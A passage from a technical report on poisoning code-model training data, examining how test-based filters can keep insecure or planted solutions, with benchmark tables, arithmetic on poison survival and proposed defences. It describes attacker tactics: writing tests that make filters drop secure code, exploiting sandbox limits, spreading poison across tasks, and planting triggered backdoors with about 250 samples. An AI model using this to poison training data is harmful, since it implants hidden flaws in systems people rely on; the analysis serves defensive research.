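The filter would sometimes discard the secure version and keep the insecure one. Yan and colleagues give `192.168.1.5` as an example of a specific address that a server can safely bind to. In a container with a different address, binding to it fails and the program crashes, while the insecure `0.0.0.0` works on any machine. Similarly, a test for a web page might check that the company name "Smith & Sons" appears in the output. Escaping turns the `&` into `&amp;`, so the escaped page fails this test and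 the vulnerable page passes.

`read_checked` can have the same problem. The guards that many sandboxes use also disable `os.getcwd`, which returns the current folder and which Python needs to resolve a relative path such as `docs`. If the tests pass the folder as a relative path, the secure function crashes and `read_plain` returns the right text. An attacker who knows the sandbox could choose tasks like these so that the filter removes the secure answers that would otherwise compete with the poisoned one.

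## How often code that passes its tests is insecure

Language models also write insecure code by accident. Several research groups have measured how often working code from these models is insecure, which gives a rough idea of how much insecure code an execution filter keeps when nobody has tampered with the data. The comparison is inexact because, in these studies, the model that wrote a solution did not also write its tests.

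### Two verdicts on the same code

Earlier researchers often measured security on one set of tasks and correctness on another, so a model could do well on both by solving algorithm puzzles and avoiding risky operations. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by testing both properties on the same code.

The CWEval benchmark has 119 short tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python and covers 31 CWE entries. The task descriptions explain what a function should do and never mention security. Each task has two oracles, which are checks that decide whether a run went wrong. The functional oracle runs the code on ordinary inputs and compares the output with the expected values. The security oracle runs it on hostile inputs and, depending on the weakness, may check the returned value, whether the program finishes in time, or whether the data is still intact after an attempted SQL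 injection.

In one task, a function must redirect a user only to addresses within a given domain. If the domain is `example.com`, `https://music.example.com` is fine, but `https://example.com.attacker.com` belongs to someone else. A solution that only checks whether the address contains "example.com" correctly allows the first but also allows the second.

For every task, Peng and colleagues wrote at least one working but insecure solution of this kind and checked that it passes the functional oracle and fails the security oracle, which shows that ordinary tests miss the weakness. They also wrote a secure solution that passes both, so a programmer can avoid the weakness and still provide all the required behaviour.

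The table shows their results for four large models from 2024, followed by newer results from *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026). The last column gives the share of working solutions that are insecure.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 50.2% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 46.7% | 40% |
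| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.0% | 38.1% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.3% | 36.2% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 70.9% | 49.9% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.1% | 53.6% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.4% | 48.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 76.5% | 54.6% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.7% | 81.2% | 4% |

The figures in the table are the baseline for a method that Al Mamun and Uddin published in October 2026. The four open-weight models received no security advice, and each wrote five solutions per task. Of the 1,737 functionally correct solutions, about 507 (29.2%) failed the security oracle. In one task, a JavaScript function stores a value from the user in an HTTP header, a line of information sent with a web page. If the value contains a line break, an attacker can add their own header lines (CWE-113). Qwen3-Coder-30B stored the value unchecked in all five attempts.

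Claude Sonnet 5.5 did far better, so the choice of model matters a great deal. The 4% may make it look slightly better than it is, since CWEval and its secure solutions have been public since early 2025 and newer models could have learned from them. Al Mamun and Uddin also ran the same model on 48 of the tasks inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could run its code and was told to check that it worked. It produced working code in 94.2% of sessions and code that was both working and secure in 86.7%. For six of the 48 tasks, all five sessions ended with an insecure solution.

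The clustering is a problem for a pipeline like SelfCodeAlign, which generates ten responses to each task and keeps one that passes. With ten attempts, GPT-4o would write at least one working solution for 90.7% of the CWEval tasks, but at least one that was also secure for only 65.3%. For about a quarter of the tasks, then, the filter would have working solutions to choose from, all of them insecure. Fifty attempts would reduce that share only slightly, to 23%.

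### Larger tasks in real projects

Three newer benchmarks test coding agents, which are models that read and edit the files of an existing project and run commands. All three start from actual vulnerabilities that programmers introduced, and the agents again get descriptions of only the required functionality.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SUSVIBES, in which an agent has to add a feature to an open-source Python project. The researchers collected changes in which developers had fixed a vulnerability, went back to the version before each fix and removed the affected feature. The project's existing tests check whether the agent's version works, and tests that came with the fix check whether it is secure. The researchers revised security tests that would have accepted only the original developers' solution.

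One of the 186 tasks is to rewrite the function that checks passwords in Django, a library for building websites. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a version that gives the right answer but returns immediately if an account has no usable password. A login attempt for that account then takes measurably less time than one for a nonexistent username, so an attacker can tell which usernames exist.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, went further back, to the moment before a programmer introduced the flaw, and gave agents the same request. Their 105 tasks come from 41 C and C++ projects and concern memory-safety flaws, where a program reads or writes memory it should not. They used a program known to trigger the original flaw to check whether agents had repeated it, and a static scanner to look for new ones. About half of the 120 scanner findings they checked by hand were false alarms.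 On average, though, only 4.9% of all solutions counted as insecure because of the scanner alone, so false alarms probably explain little of the result.

The largest of the three is *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026). It turned each of 150 vulnerabilities into three tasks: rewriting the affected functions, the whole files, or a large part of the project. The 450 tasks cover seven languages and 24 CWE entries. Six agents attempted each task once, and hidden tests graded the results.

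| Benchmark | Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUSVIBES | OpenHands, Gemini 3 Pro | 50.5% | 10.8% | 79% |
| SUSVIBES | SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| SecureVibeBench | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 23.8% | 49% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | about 90% | 25.1% | about 72% |

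For SUSVIBES, the table uses the newest model that Zhao and colleagues tested. With SWE-agent, the older Claude 4 Sonnet wrote more working code (57.0%) but slightly less code that was also secure (11.8%). Both models' prompts included a general reminder to consider security. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, the six agents ranged from 73.6% to 91.3% for working code and from 16.4% to 25.1% for code that was also secure.

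The rates are much higher than on CWEval, partly because the tasks are harder and partly because Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects. The agents may also have seen the original code in training. Security experts who read 20 failed attempts per model found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. This can happen in real use too, but it makes the rate of insecure code higher on a benchmark of known flaws than it would be in new work.

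The share of attempts that were both working and secure also varied by type of weakness. Across all six agents, it was 34.3% for memory-safety tasks, 2.4% for server-side request forgery (where an attacker gets a server to fetch an address of the attacker's choosing) and 0.7% for information exposure (where a program reveals data it should withhold). Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a careful programmer routinely checks the length of a buffer, but can't tell from the code alone which data a user is allowed to see.

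### Accidental flaws among planted ones

As far as anyone knows, nobody poisoned any of these models, so a poisoned solution in a dataset can look just like an accidentally insecure one. If a reviewer finds a function that puts a user's text into an HTTP header without checking it, an attacker may have planted it, or an ordinary model may have written it, as Qwen3-Coder-30B did five times out of five. A security test can find the flaw but cannot show where it came from. A team that only wants clean data can delete the solution either way. The origin matters more when the team is deciding whether to trust other files from the same source.

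Ordinary insecure code hides poisoned solutions better for some weaknesses than for others. A planted solution that reveals too much data would be nearly invisible, because most working code for such tasks does the same. But an attacker has little reason to teach a model something it already does almost every time. Poisoning is more useful for weaknesses that models usually avoid, but there fewer ordinary solutions hide the planted ones.

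The same measurements mean that a unit-test filter leaves insecure code in the data even without an attacker. A model learns from this code as it would from poisoned code, but accidental flaws vary more than copies of one payload, so they may teach any single flaw less strongly.

Asking for secure code when generating the solutions helps, but how much depends on the model. Wu and colleagues repeated their experiment with one added sentence telling the agent to make its code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by only 1.1 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working solutions fell by only 1.5 points, but nearly half of its working solutions were still insecure.

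### How many ordinary tasks involve security

These percentages do not apply directly to a whole instruction dataset, because the researchers chose tasks in which a security mistake is possible. Most programming exercises are different. For example, a function that sorts a list or calculates a factorial normally handles nothing that needs protecting.

In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) give a rough count of the security-relevant problems in KodCode, the dataset whose tests must reach full branch coverage. To find tasks for training models to write safer code, they had a language model search the dataset for problems where a plausible solution could contain a weakness with a CWE number. The model marked 1,327 of about 487,000 problems.

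The size of this share depends on which of the paper's two descriptions is right. In the appendix, the researchers start from all of KodCode and use o3-mini as the classifier, which gives 0.27%. In the main text, they first cut the dataset to a tenth of its size and then use GPT-4o-mini, which gives about 2.7%.

The expected number of insecure solutions is the number of pairs, times the share of tasks that involve security, times the share of working code for such tasks that is insecure. CWEval's rates are the best available for the last factor, because its tasks are short functions like those in most instruction data. Consider a dataset of 100,000 pairs that all passed functional tests, with solutions written by models like the four open-weight ones. With KodCode's share of security-relevant tasks, about 80 or about 800 of the solutions would be insecure, depending on which description is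 right. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the solutions, the number would be about 11 or 110. Applying the open-weight models' 29.2% to every pair, as if every task involved security, would give 29,200.

Planted code is also harder to hide among fewer accidentally insecure solutions. Hossen and colleagues poisoned 162 samples, 1% of their data. By the same arithmetic, an ordinary dataset of that size would contain 13 to 130 accidentally insecure solutions, spread over many kinds of weakness. If all 162 planted solutions had the same flaw, it could stand out in a count by CWE number, provided the team has a tool that recognises it.

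The count of 1,327 is probably too low, but it is hard to tell by how much. All of the marked problems come from three of KodCode's twelve subsets. The most common label was uncontrolled recursion (CWE-674), where a function calls itself so many times that the program crashes. Recursion is a standard technique in competitive programming, which KodCode also covers, so it would be strange if the other nine subsets contained no such problem. The classifier may not have been run on those subsets, or it may have applied its criterion unevenly.

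The classifier also had to predict a weakness from the task, which language models are not very good at. Zhao and colleagues let Claude 4 Sonnet choose the relevant entries from a list of CWE types before it wrote any code. It picked about seven per task and still missed a third or more of the correct ones. SecPI's classifier had an easier job because it needed only one plausible weakness, but it could easily overlook one that the task doesn't hint at. For instance, a task might ask for a calculator that evaluates a typed formula. A solution that passes the text to Python's `eval` function works on every ordinary formula, but it also runs any other Python code a user types. A model may also add something the task didn't ask for, like the method in `EmailProcessor` that opens a web browser.

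However, some of the 1,327 problems are hardly dangerous. The labels include 210 for uncontrolled recursion and 126 for weak random numbers, which matter in a password generator but not in a dice game. Path traversal, with 201 labels, is more serious. The insecure share for these problems may therefore be higher or lower than CWEval's.

KodCode consists largely of exercises. Datasets built from web applications or from agents' work in real projects probably contain far more security-relevant tasks. A team can estimate the share in its own data by having someone with security experience read a few hundred randomly chosen tasks and their solutions. The sample has to include tasks that a classifier has cleared, because any security-relevant tasks it missed will be among them.

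## When the same source writes the solution and its tests

CWEval and similar benchmarks use tests written independently of the models being tested. In SelfCodeAlign, the same model writes both the solution and its tests, so a pass shows only that two pieces of text from one source agree. That is weak evidence if the tests are poor or repeat the solution's mistakes, and no evidence if the source is an attacker.

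### What experts found in synthetic tests

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, built a pipeline modelled on SelfCodeAlign and had programmers review its tests. DeepSeek-V3 wrote both the solutions and the tests. The reviewers received 300 Python samples, 200 that had passed their tests and 100 that had failed. Junior experts judged each set of tests and added tests for error handling and edge cases (unusual inputs such as an empty list). Two senior experts then corrected and extended the juniors' tests.

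Only 21% of the synthetic test sets were correct and complete. Another 53.6% were correct but left part of the required behaviour untested, so missing tests were a more common problem than incorrect ones.

The researchers also ran every solution against the experts' tests and compared the verdicts using Cohen's kappa. This statistic measures how often two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

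kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the study, kappa was 0.07 between the synthetic and expert tests and 0.77 between the junior and senior experts. If two judges each passed half of the solutions, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and these kappas would correspond to 53.5% and 88.5% agreement. Leaving out the test sets that contained mistakes raised the kappa between the synthetic and expert tests only to 0.09.

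Of the solutions that failed the synthetic tests, 49% passed the junior experts' tests. If the kappa of 0.07 holds for those tests too, about 57% of the accepted solutions passed them, only about eight points more than the rejected ones. Some of the disagreement may come from strict expert tests, since a test for error handling can fail a good solution if the task never mentions errors. But the synthetic tests also had an advantage, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote them from the task description alone, so a flawed solution could not bias them. In StarCoder2-Instruct, by contrast, the tests come after the solution in the same response.

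Better instructions to the test writer help somewhat. In a second version of the instructions, the test writer also saw a solution and the existing tests, and had to write about eight tests for edge cases and neglected parts of the code. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on data filtered this way solved 3 percentage points more of the benchmark problems. In a third version, the test writer saw several solutions and had to write tests that some of them would fail, which added one more point. None of the instructions mentions security.

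The fine-tuned model improved when solutions had to pass two tests of the same simple kind instead of one, but got worse when they had to pass three or four, partly because the filter then removed more of the hard problems.

Gureja and colleagues recommend accepting solutions that pass most of their tests, with the best results at thresholds of 60% to 80%. This is risky for security. If only one of a solution's eight tests uses hostile input, an insecure solution can fail that test and still pass 87.5% of them. A team that relaxes its threshold should still require solutions to pass every security test.

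### Coverage and mutation score

A team that cannot have experts read its tests needs an automatic measure of their quality, and the usual one is coverage. Line coverage is the share of lines that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that they reach. On both measures, a test that calls a function and ignores the result scores the same as one that makes the same call and compares the result with the right answer.

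Mutation testing addresses this by running the tests on many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as `<` replaced by `<=`. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails on it. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants killed.

*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a Java problem for which a model's tests reached 100% line and branch coverage but a mutation score of 4%, meaning they detected only 4% of the small faults deliberately introduced into the code.

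Their example of a date-checking function shows how a test can miss a change. For months with 30 days, the function rejects a day if `day < 1`, while the mutant rejects it if `day <= 1` and so wrongly refuses the first of April, June, September and November. Models tend to test an impossible day, such as 0, and a day well inside the month, and both versions give the same answers for these. Only a test that uses the first day of one of those months kills the mutant.

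To get stronger tests, the researchers gave the model a list of the surviving mutants and asked for tests to kill them. This raised the score to about 89% on two sets of Java problems. But the method assumes that the code is right. If a new test fails on the original program, the model repairs the test or the pipeline drops it. Applied to a poisoned solution, the method would produce thorough tests that accept the poisoned behaviour.

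Researchers have long disagreed about whether coverage or mutation score predicts how well tests find real bugs. Two influential studies of mostly human-written tests found that much of the relationship disappears once the number of tests is held constant. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the analysis with 11 language models and 318 faulty methods from real Java projects. Each model wrote tests twice, once from the corrected method and once from the faulty one. A bug counted as found if at least one test passed on the corrected version and failed on the faulty one.

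When the starting point was corrected code, average branch coverage and mutation score each had a correlation of 0.86, across models, with the share of bugs found. This is based on 13 data points, with two models counted twice because they ran in two modes. Among test suites from the same model, the correlations were weak, typically below 0.2 for coverage. So a team can use these scores to choose a model to write its tests, but they are a poor guide to which individual solutions that model has tested well.

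When the starting code was faulty, coverage predicted bug finding poorly, even between models. Mutation testing does not apply in this case, because it needs tests that pass on the original code, which excludes any test that exposes the bug.

In one of their examples, a Java method should treat two texts as equal if they have the same content, even if the program stores them as different types. The faulty version returns false when the types differ. A model that saw the corrected method wrote a test that expects true, but after seeing the faulty method, the same model copied the bug into its test and expected false. A filter for training data has to work under these conditions because the solutions it screens may be wrong.

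### A check that nobody wrote

Code can score perfectly on both coverage and mutation testing and still have a security hole, because both measures work only from the code that exists. For example, ordinary tests completely cover `read_plain`, the file reader without a path check. The missing check has no lines or branches, so a coverage report cannot list it as untested. A mutation tool might replace the slash that joins folder and name with a multiplication sign, or replace the folder with `None`. Both mutants crash, so the ordinary tests kill them and the mutation score is perfect.

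The secure `read_checked` scores worse than the insecure version on mutation testing as well as on coverage, because a mutant that skips the check survives unless some test tries to read a file outside the folder. A low score on either measure shows that the protection is untested, but neither measure can detect that a protection is missing.

If at least one of several solutions to a task contains the check, a team can use that solution to test the others. To kill the mutant that skips the check, a test must use a name such as `../secret.txt`. Running that test on the other solutions exposes `read_plain`.

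### Shared blind spots

A model that overlooks a weakness when it writes the code will probably overlook it again when it writes the tests. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions to a type of task have a certain flaw, and 30% of its test sets would miss that flaw. If the two errors were independent, 9% of all solutions would be flawed and pass. If the same misunderstanding causes both, that share rises towards 30%, and the filter removes hardly any of the flawed solutions.

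Solutions with some protection show the problem best. This version of the file reader rejects names that start with two dots:

```python
def read_guarded(folder, name):
    if name.startswith(".."):
        raise ValueError("file is outside the folder")
    return (Path(folder) / name).read_text()

read_guarded(docs, "../secret.txt")             # raises ValueError
read_guarded(docs, "reports/../../secret.txt")  # returns "password: heron"
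```

A model that treats path traversal as "names that start with two dots" would write this guard and naturally test it with the first call. That test passes, covers the guard and looks like a security test.

In *DUALGAUGE*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in code from language models and from coding agents. They gave both 307 tasks described only in words, ran functional and security tests on the results, and read 30 failed cases from each. Of ten failures to control input, nine contained a guard that looked reasonable but did not stop the attack.

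The agents could run their code and revise it, but the only tests they had were the ones they wrote. If a partial guard passed an agent's own checks, the agent had no reason to change it. The agents' revisions mostly fixed servers that would not start, port conflicts and missing imports. OpenHands submitted its work once its own tests passed. In Python, 9.5% of its solutions were both correct and secure, compared with 24.3% for Codex, which used the same model, so the software around a model also makes a large difference. The audit is small, and newer models may write better guards. But the mechanism depends only on the code and the checks coming from the same understanding of the task, not on the model's skill.

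The best measurement of shared errors covers solutions rather than tests. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 programming contest problems in five languages. They kept the solutions that passed three basic tests and compared them in pairs. If two solutions each fail 3 of 10 tests, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance (3 × 3 / 10). On average, 65.9% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, rising to 71.8% for edge cases. Failures overlapped most between solutions from the same model.

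The researchers also let solutions vote on the answer, as some pipelines do. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all five solutions came from one model, that share was only 24%. Some of the shared failures reflect difficult inputs that anyone might get wrong. It is a fairly safe inference that tests share errors with solutions in the same way, because a model that misses an input can neither handle it nor test it.

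### When an attacker writes the tests

An attacker who controls both a solution and its tests can choose tests that the solution passes. This can happen when a team downloads a dataset that includes tests, when someone tampers with the files between two stages of a pipeline, or when the model that writes both is poisoned. Rerunning the tests shows only that the solution is consistent with them.

An attacker who can see the tests is nearly as well off as one who writes them. To find gaps in test suites, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, gave language models a correct program and asked for a version with a subtle bug that passes the existing tests. The problems came from two Python benchmarks, HumanEval, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and MBPP, with 3. Self-written test sets contain roughly as many. The researchers then used a much larger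 set of tests to check whether the bug was real. The table shows how often their best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a buggy program that passed the existing tests and failed the larger set.

| What the model had | Attempts | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests | 1 | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| No tests | 1 | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| The tests and reports of failures | Up to 3 | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| Only reports of failures | Up to 3 | 83.5% | 89.4% |

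Hiding the tests helped a lot, but reporting which inputs had failed removed most of the benefit. A pipeline that accepts outside contributions should therefore keep its tests private and return no details when a solution fails. However, these bugs affected ordinary behaviour. A payload that leaves ordinary results unchanged passes hidden functional tests even if the attacker knows nothing about them.

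A set of tests used to filter many solutions is an even better target. Code Llama's pipeline used one set of tests for ten solutions. An attacker who controlled such a set could include a test that passes only if `../secret.txt` returns the password. The filter would then discard every secure solution to the task and keep the insecure ones, even though the attacker wrote none of them.

### Replacing the supplied tests

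The simplest defence is to discard all tests that arrive with a solution and have a different model write new ones from the instruction alone. This removes tests that check nothing, tests that pass only if the flaw is present, and the attacker's advantage of knowing the tests in advance. Because the new model doesn't see the solution, it also can't copy a bug from it into the tests.

Tests written from the description alone were also the weakest of the three kinds in Gureja and colleagues' comparison. They can reject good solutions over details that the instruction leaves open. Patir and colleagues audited 15 functional failures and found that 14 had the wrong form of output, such as an invented JSON wrapper, rather than a wrong calculation. Giving the test writer the function's name and parameters, but not its body, avoids some of these rejections.

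A different model writing the tests will still share some blind spots with the one that wrote the solution. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, even the least similar pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, failed together more often than chance predicts. When Gureja and colleagues used three test writers instead of one, the fine-tuned model gained 3 points in C++ and 1 in Java, but lost 1 in Python. The main reason to have a different source write the tests is to guard against a poisoned or careless source, and the change is unlikely to improve the data much.

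New tests do not help if the attacker also wrote the instruction. For example, when the instruction is to write a download function "that accepts any certificate", an honest test writer will write tests that require the flaw.

### Testing solutions against their siblings' tests

SelfCodeAlign generates ten responses to a task, each with its own tests, and the filter runs each set of tests only on the solution it came with. A team could instead run all ten solutions against all ten sets, which takes 100 runs per task instead of ten but no additional text from the model. A solution could then no longer pass just because its own tests are easy, and if an attacker controlled one response, its solution would also be run against nine sets of tests the attacker didn't write.

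When a solution fails a sibling's test, either the solution or the test could be wrong, because roughly a quarter of synthetic test sets contain mistakes. Dropping every test that most siblings fail can remove a test that exposes a security flaw. If nine responses contain `read_plain` and one contains `read_checked` with a test for `../secret.txt`, nine solutions fail that test, and a majority vote would treat it as faulty. A person, or at least a separate model, should review tests that some siblings pass and others fail before the pipeline drops them.

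The method also needs solutions with the same interface. If the task doesn't specify the names of a class's methods, correct solutions can fail each other's tests because their method names differ. And if one poisoned model wrote all ten responses, they may all contain the payload, and their tests may not check for it. None of the studies discussed here tried this method on poisoned data, so its value against an attack is unmeasured.

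### Recording the result outside the solution's process

Good tests don't help if the solution can interfere with them. In Python, the code under test and its assertions usually run in the same process, and the code runs first. It can end the program before any assertion runs, change the functions that the tests rely on, or return an object that compares equal to everything. A filter that checks only the exit code accepts all three.

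A marker printed after the last assertion catches an early exit and tests that never started, which also happens by accident. But code in the same process may be able to read the marker and print it itself. It is safer to keep the expected results outside the sandbox and compare them there:

```python
import json, subprocess

def all_cases_pass(cases, sandbox_command):
    passed = 0
    for arguments, expected in cases:
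        try:
            run = subprocess.run(sandbox_command, input=json.dumps(arguments),
                                 capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=5)
            if run.returncode == 0 and json.loads(run.stdout) == expected:
                passed += 1
        except (subprocess.TimeoutExpired, ValueError):
            pass
    return len(cases) > 0 and passed == len(cases)
```

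Here `sandbox_command` starts a fresh container with a small program that reads the arguments, calls the solution and prints the result as JSON text. The solution never has access to the expected result, so it has to compute the answer. The outer program counts the completed comparisons and rejects a solution with no test cases. An object defined to equal everything cannot pass the comparison that way, because the result is converted to text first.

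Some harmless solutions fail this check because they print progress messages or return a value that JSON cannot represent, such as a set. Tasks that ask for a class need a longer script of calls. In these cases, a team can instead run assertions inside the sandbox and require the expected number of test reports, which catches accidents but not a determined attacker. `read_plain` also passes the outside comparison.

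## Measuring how much poison the filter lets through

An execution filter rejects clean solutions as well as poisoned ones. The proportion of poisoned solutions in the data falls if the filter rejects them at a higher rate than clean ones, and rises if it rejects them at a lower rate.

The calculation needs three numbers. The poison share p is the fraction of poisoned samples among all candidates before the filter runs. The clean survival rate a is the share of clean candidates that pass, and the poison survival rate b is the share of poisoned candidates that pass. The poison share among the remaining samples is

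share after filtering = pb / (pb + (1 − p)a)

The top of the fraction is the poison that passes, and the bottom is everything that passes.

Suppose 1,000 of a pipeline's 100,000 candidates are poisoned, so p = 1%. Let a be 24.1%, the share of CodeQwen1.5-7B's responses that passed their own tests in SelfCodeAlign. Then 23,859 of the 99,000 clean candidates pass, and the result depends on b.

| Poison survival rate b | Poisoned solutions that pass | Poison share after filtering |
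|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 4.0% |
| 24.1% | 241 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 50 | 0.2% |

If the filter rejects three quarters of all candidates but passes every poisoned solution, it quadruples the poison share. In general, it multiplies the odds of poison (the ratio of poisoned to clean samples) by b/a, where a is the pass rate of clean samples and b is the pass rate of poisoned ones. The poison share therefore rises whenever b exceeds a.

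Rejecting more solutions therefore doesn't make a filter safer if the rejections come from wrong tests or missing libraries. These problems lower a, but an attacker who knows the sandbox can avoid them. If better tests raised a to 80%, a poison share of 1% would grow to only 1.2%, even if every poisoned solution passed.

### Keeping one response per task

SelfCodeAlign keeps one passing response per task at random. Suppose one of the ten responses is poisoned and passes, and the other nine are clean and pass independently of each other with probability a. The chance that the pipeline picks the poisoned one is

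(1 − (1 − a)^10) / (10a)

To see why, suppose first that each of the ten responses passes independently with probability a. The task then produces a training pair with probability 1 − (1 − a)^10, and each response has a tenth of that probability of being picked for the pair. A response has to pass to be picked, so dividing by a gives the probability that a passing response is picked.

With a = 24.1%, the pipeline has about a 39% chance of choosing the poisoned response, compared with 10% if it picked one of the ten responses without running them. The chance is higher when clean code passes less often, rising from 20% if a is 50% to 80% if a is 5%.

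Independence is only an approximation, because some tasks are much harder than others or lead the model to write bad tests. With CodeQwen1.5-7B, 44% of the tasks had no passing response at all, and on those tasks the pipeline would always pick a poisoned response that passed. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that clean responses never pass on 44% of the tasks and pass 43% of the time on the rest, which keeps the overall pass rate the same. The poisoned response's chance of being picked then rises from 39% to about 57%.

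This correction assumes that the poisoned response passes hard tasks as often as easy ones. That is plausible if an attacker wrote both the solution and its tests. A poisoned response from the same model as its siblings would tend to fail the same tasks, so its advantage would be smaller.

Over a whole dataset, keeping only one response per task makes little difference to the poison share. If a tenth of all tasks had one poisoned response each, 1% of all responses would be poisoned, as would about 4.1% of the final pairs, compared with 4.0% from the simpler formula. But it does affect how an attacker should distribute the poison. Under the independence assumption, a hundred poisoned responses spread over a hundred tasks lead to about 39 poisoned pairs, while the same hundred in ten tasks lead to only ten, because each task contributes at most one pair.

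### The number of survivors

A small share of poison can still be enough for an attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on web text, adding documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

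The same pattern held in fine-tuning. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to answer harmful requests if a trigger was present, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding more harmless data had little effect.

If 1% of the candidates are poisoned, a filter with b = 5% lets through 50 poisoned solutions out of 100,000 candidates and 500 out of a million. Poisoned solutions make up 0.2% of the filtered data in both cases, but only the larger dataset contains more than 250 of them. To get 250 through, an attacker needs 250 attempts if b is 100%, about 1,040 if b is 24.1% and 5,000 if b is 5%.

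The figure of 250 comes from an attack that makes a model write nonsense, so it is not a safety limit for code, where other payloads may need more or fewer samples. Triggered attacks also have an advantage over untriggered poison, because the trigger occurs only in poisoned samples and nothing in the clean data contradicts it. Without a trigger, a model that sees 250 file readers that lack a path check may also see thousands that have one. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues always matched the poisoned examples with an equal number of harmful requests that the model should refuse, and varied only the amount of unrelated data, so they did not test what happens when secure solutions to the same kind of task greatly outnumber insecure ones.

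For untriggered poison, a team should also calculate the poison share within each kind of task, because a dataset with 0.2% poison overall could have 30% among its file-reading tasks.

### Poison in downloaded pairs and seed code

The poison survival rate depends on who wrote the solution and what they knew about the filter. An attacker has the most control when a team adds someone else's instruction pairs to its own candidates. BigCode's filter is public, so an attacker can run it beforehand and contribute only solutions that pass.

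Tran and colleagues already did something similar, sending a request back to the model when the generated script failed their quality checks. Adding a test run to that loop would be easy. *Train in Vain (2026)* describes poison that preserves the code's function and is meant to stop people from training on a dataset without permission. Passing functional tests is close to a design goal for such poison.

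If the pairs come with their own tests, b should therefore be close to 100%. If the team writes new tests, a payload that leaves ordinary results unchanged should pass about as often as correct clean code. Chua and colleagues' experiment supports this, because the models' pass rates hardly changed when their programs also opened a reverse shell. The enrichment also depends on the rest of the data. If all the clean pairs have already passed similar tests and a is about 95%, the poison share stays near 1%. It quadruples only if the attacker's tested solutions are mixed with raw model output.

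Poisoned seed code is less likely to reach the solution, because SelfCodeAlign does not carry the seed's code over into it. *OpenCodeInstruct* likewise kept the 1.43 million tasks that a model wrote from Python functions but discarded the solutions that OSS-Instruct produced with them.

A seed can still influence the task. A seed function that downloads files without checking certificates could lead to a task that asks for the same behavior, and an ordinary model would then write the insecure code. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often this happens.

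The closest evidence is about web text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied synthetic rewriting, where a model paraphrases web pages into cleaner prose before training. They planted four kinds of poison, each in about 250 to 300 documents, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| What they planted | Documents in which it survived |
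|---|---|
| Harmful answer to a request | 70.0% |
| Trigger attached to that request | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
| Trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of an earlier question | 1.0% |

Rewriting preserved ideas but not exact strings. By analogy, a rewriting step is more likely to preserve a habit such as skipping a certificate check than a trigger phrase or the address of an attacker's server. It may even turn a backdoor into untriggered poison by keeping the insecure solution and removing the trigger.

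The analogy is limited because GPT-4o-mini was told to paraphrase, and so to preserve the meaning, while SelfCodeAlign's model writes a new solution without seeing the old one. The rates of 65% to 70% are more relevant to pipelines that have a model clean up existing solutions. Even there, they are only a rough guide, because the model might fix the flaw as it rewrites the code.

### Poison in the model that writes the data

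An attacker might also poison the model that generates the training data. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested how much of that poison reaches the data. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on data containing 2% poison, gave it ordinary requests from other parts of the same datasets, and measured the infection rate, the share of its answers that contained the payload.

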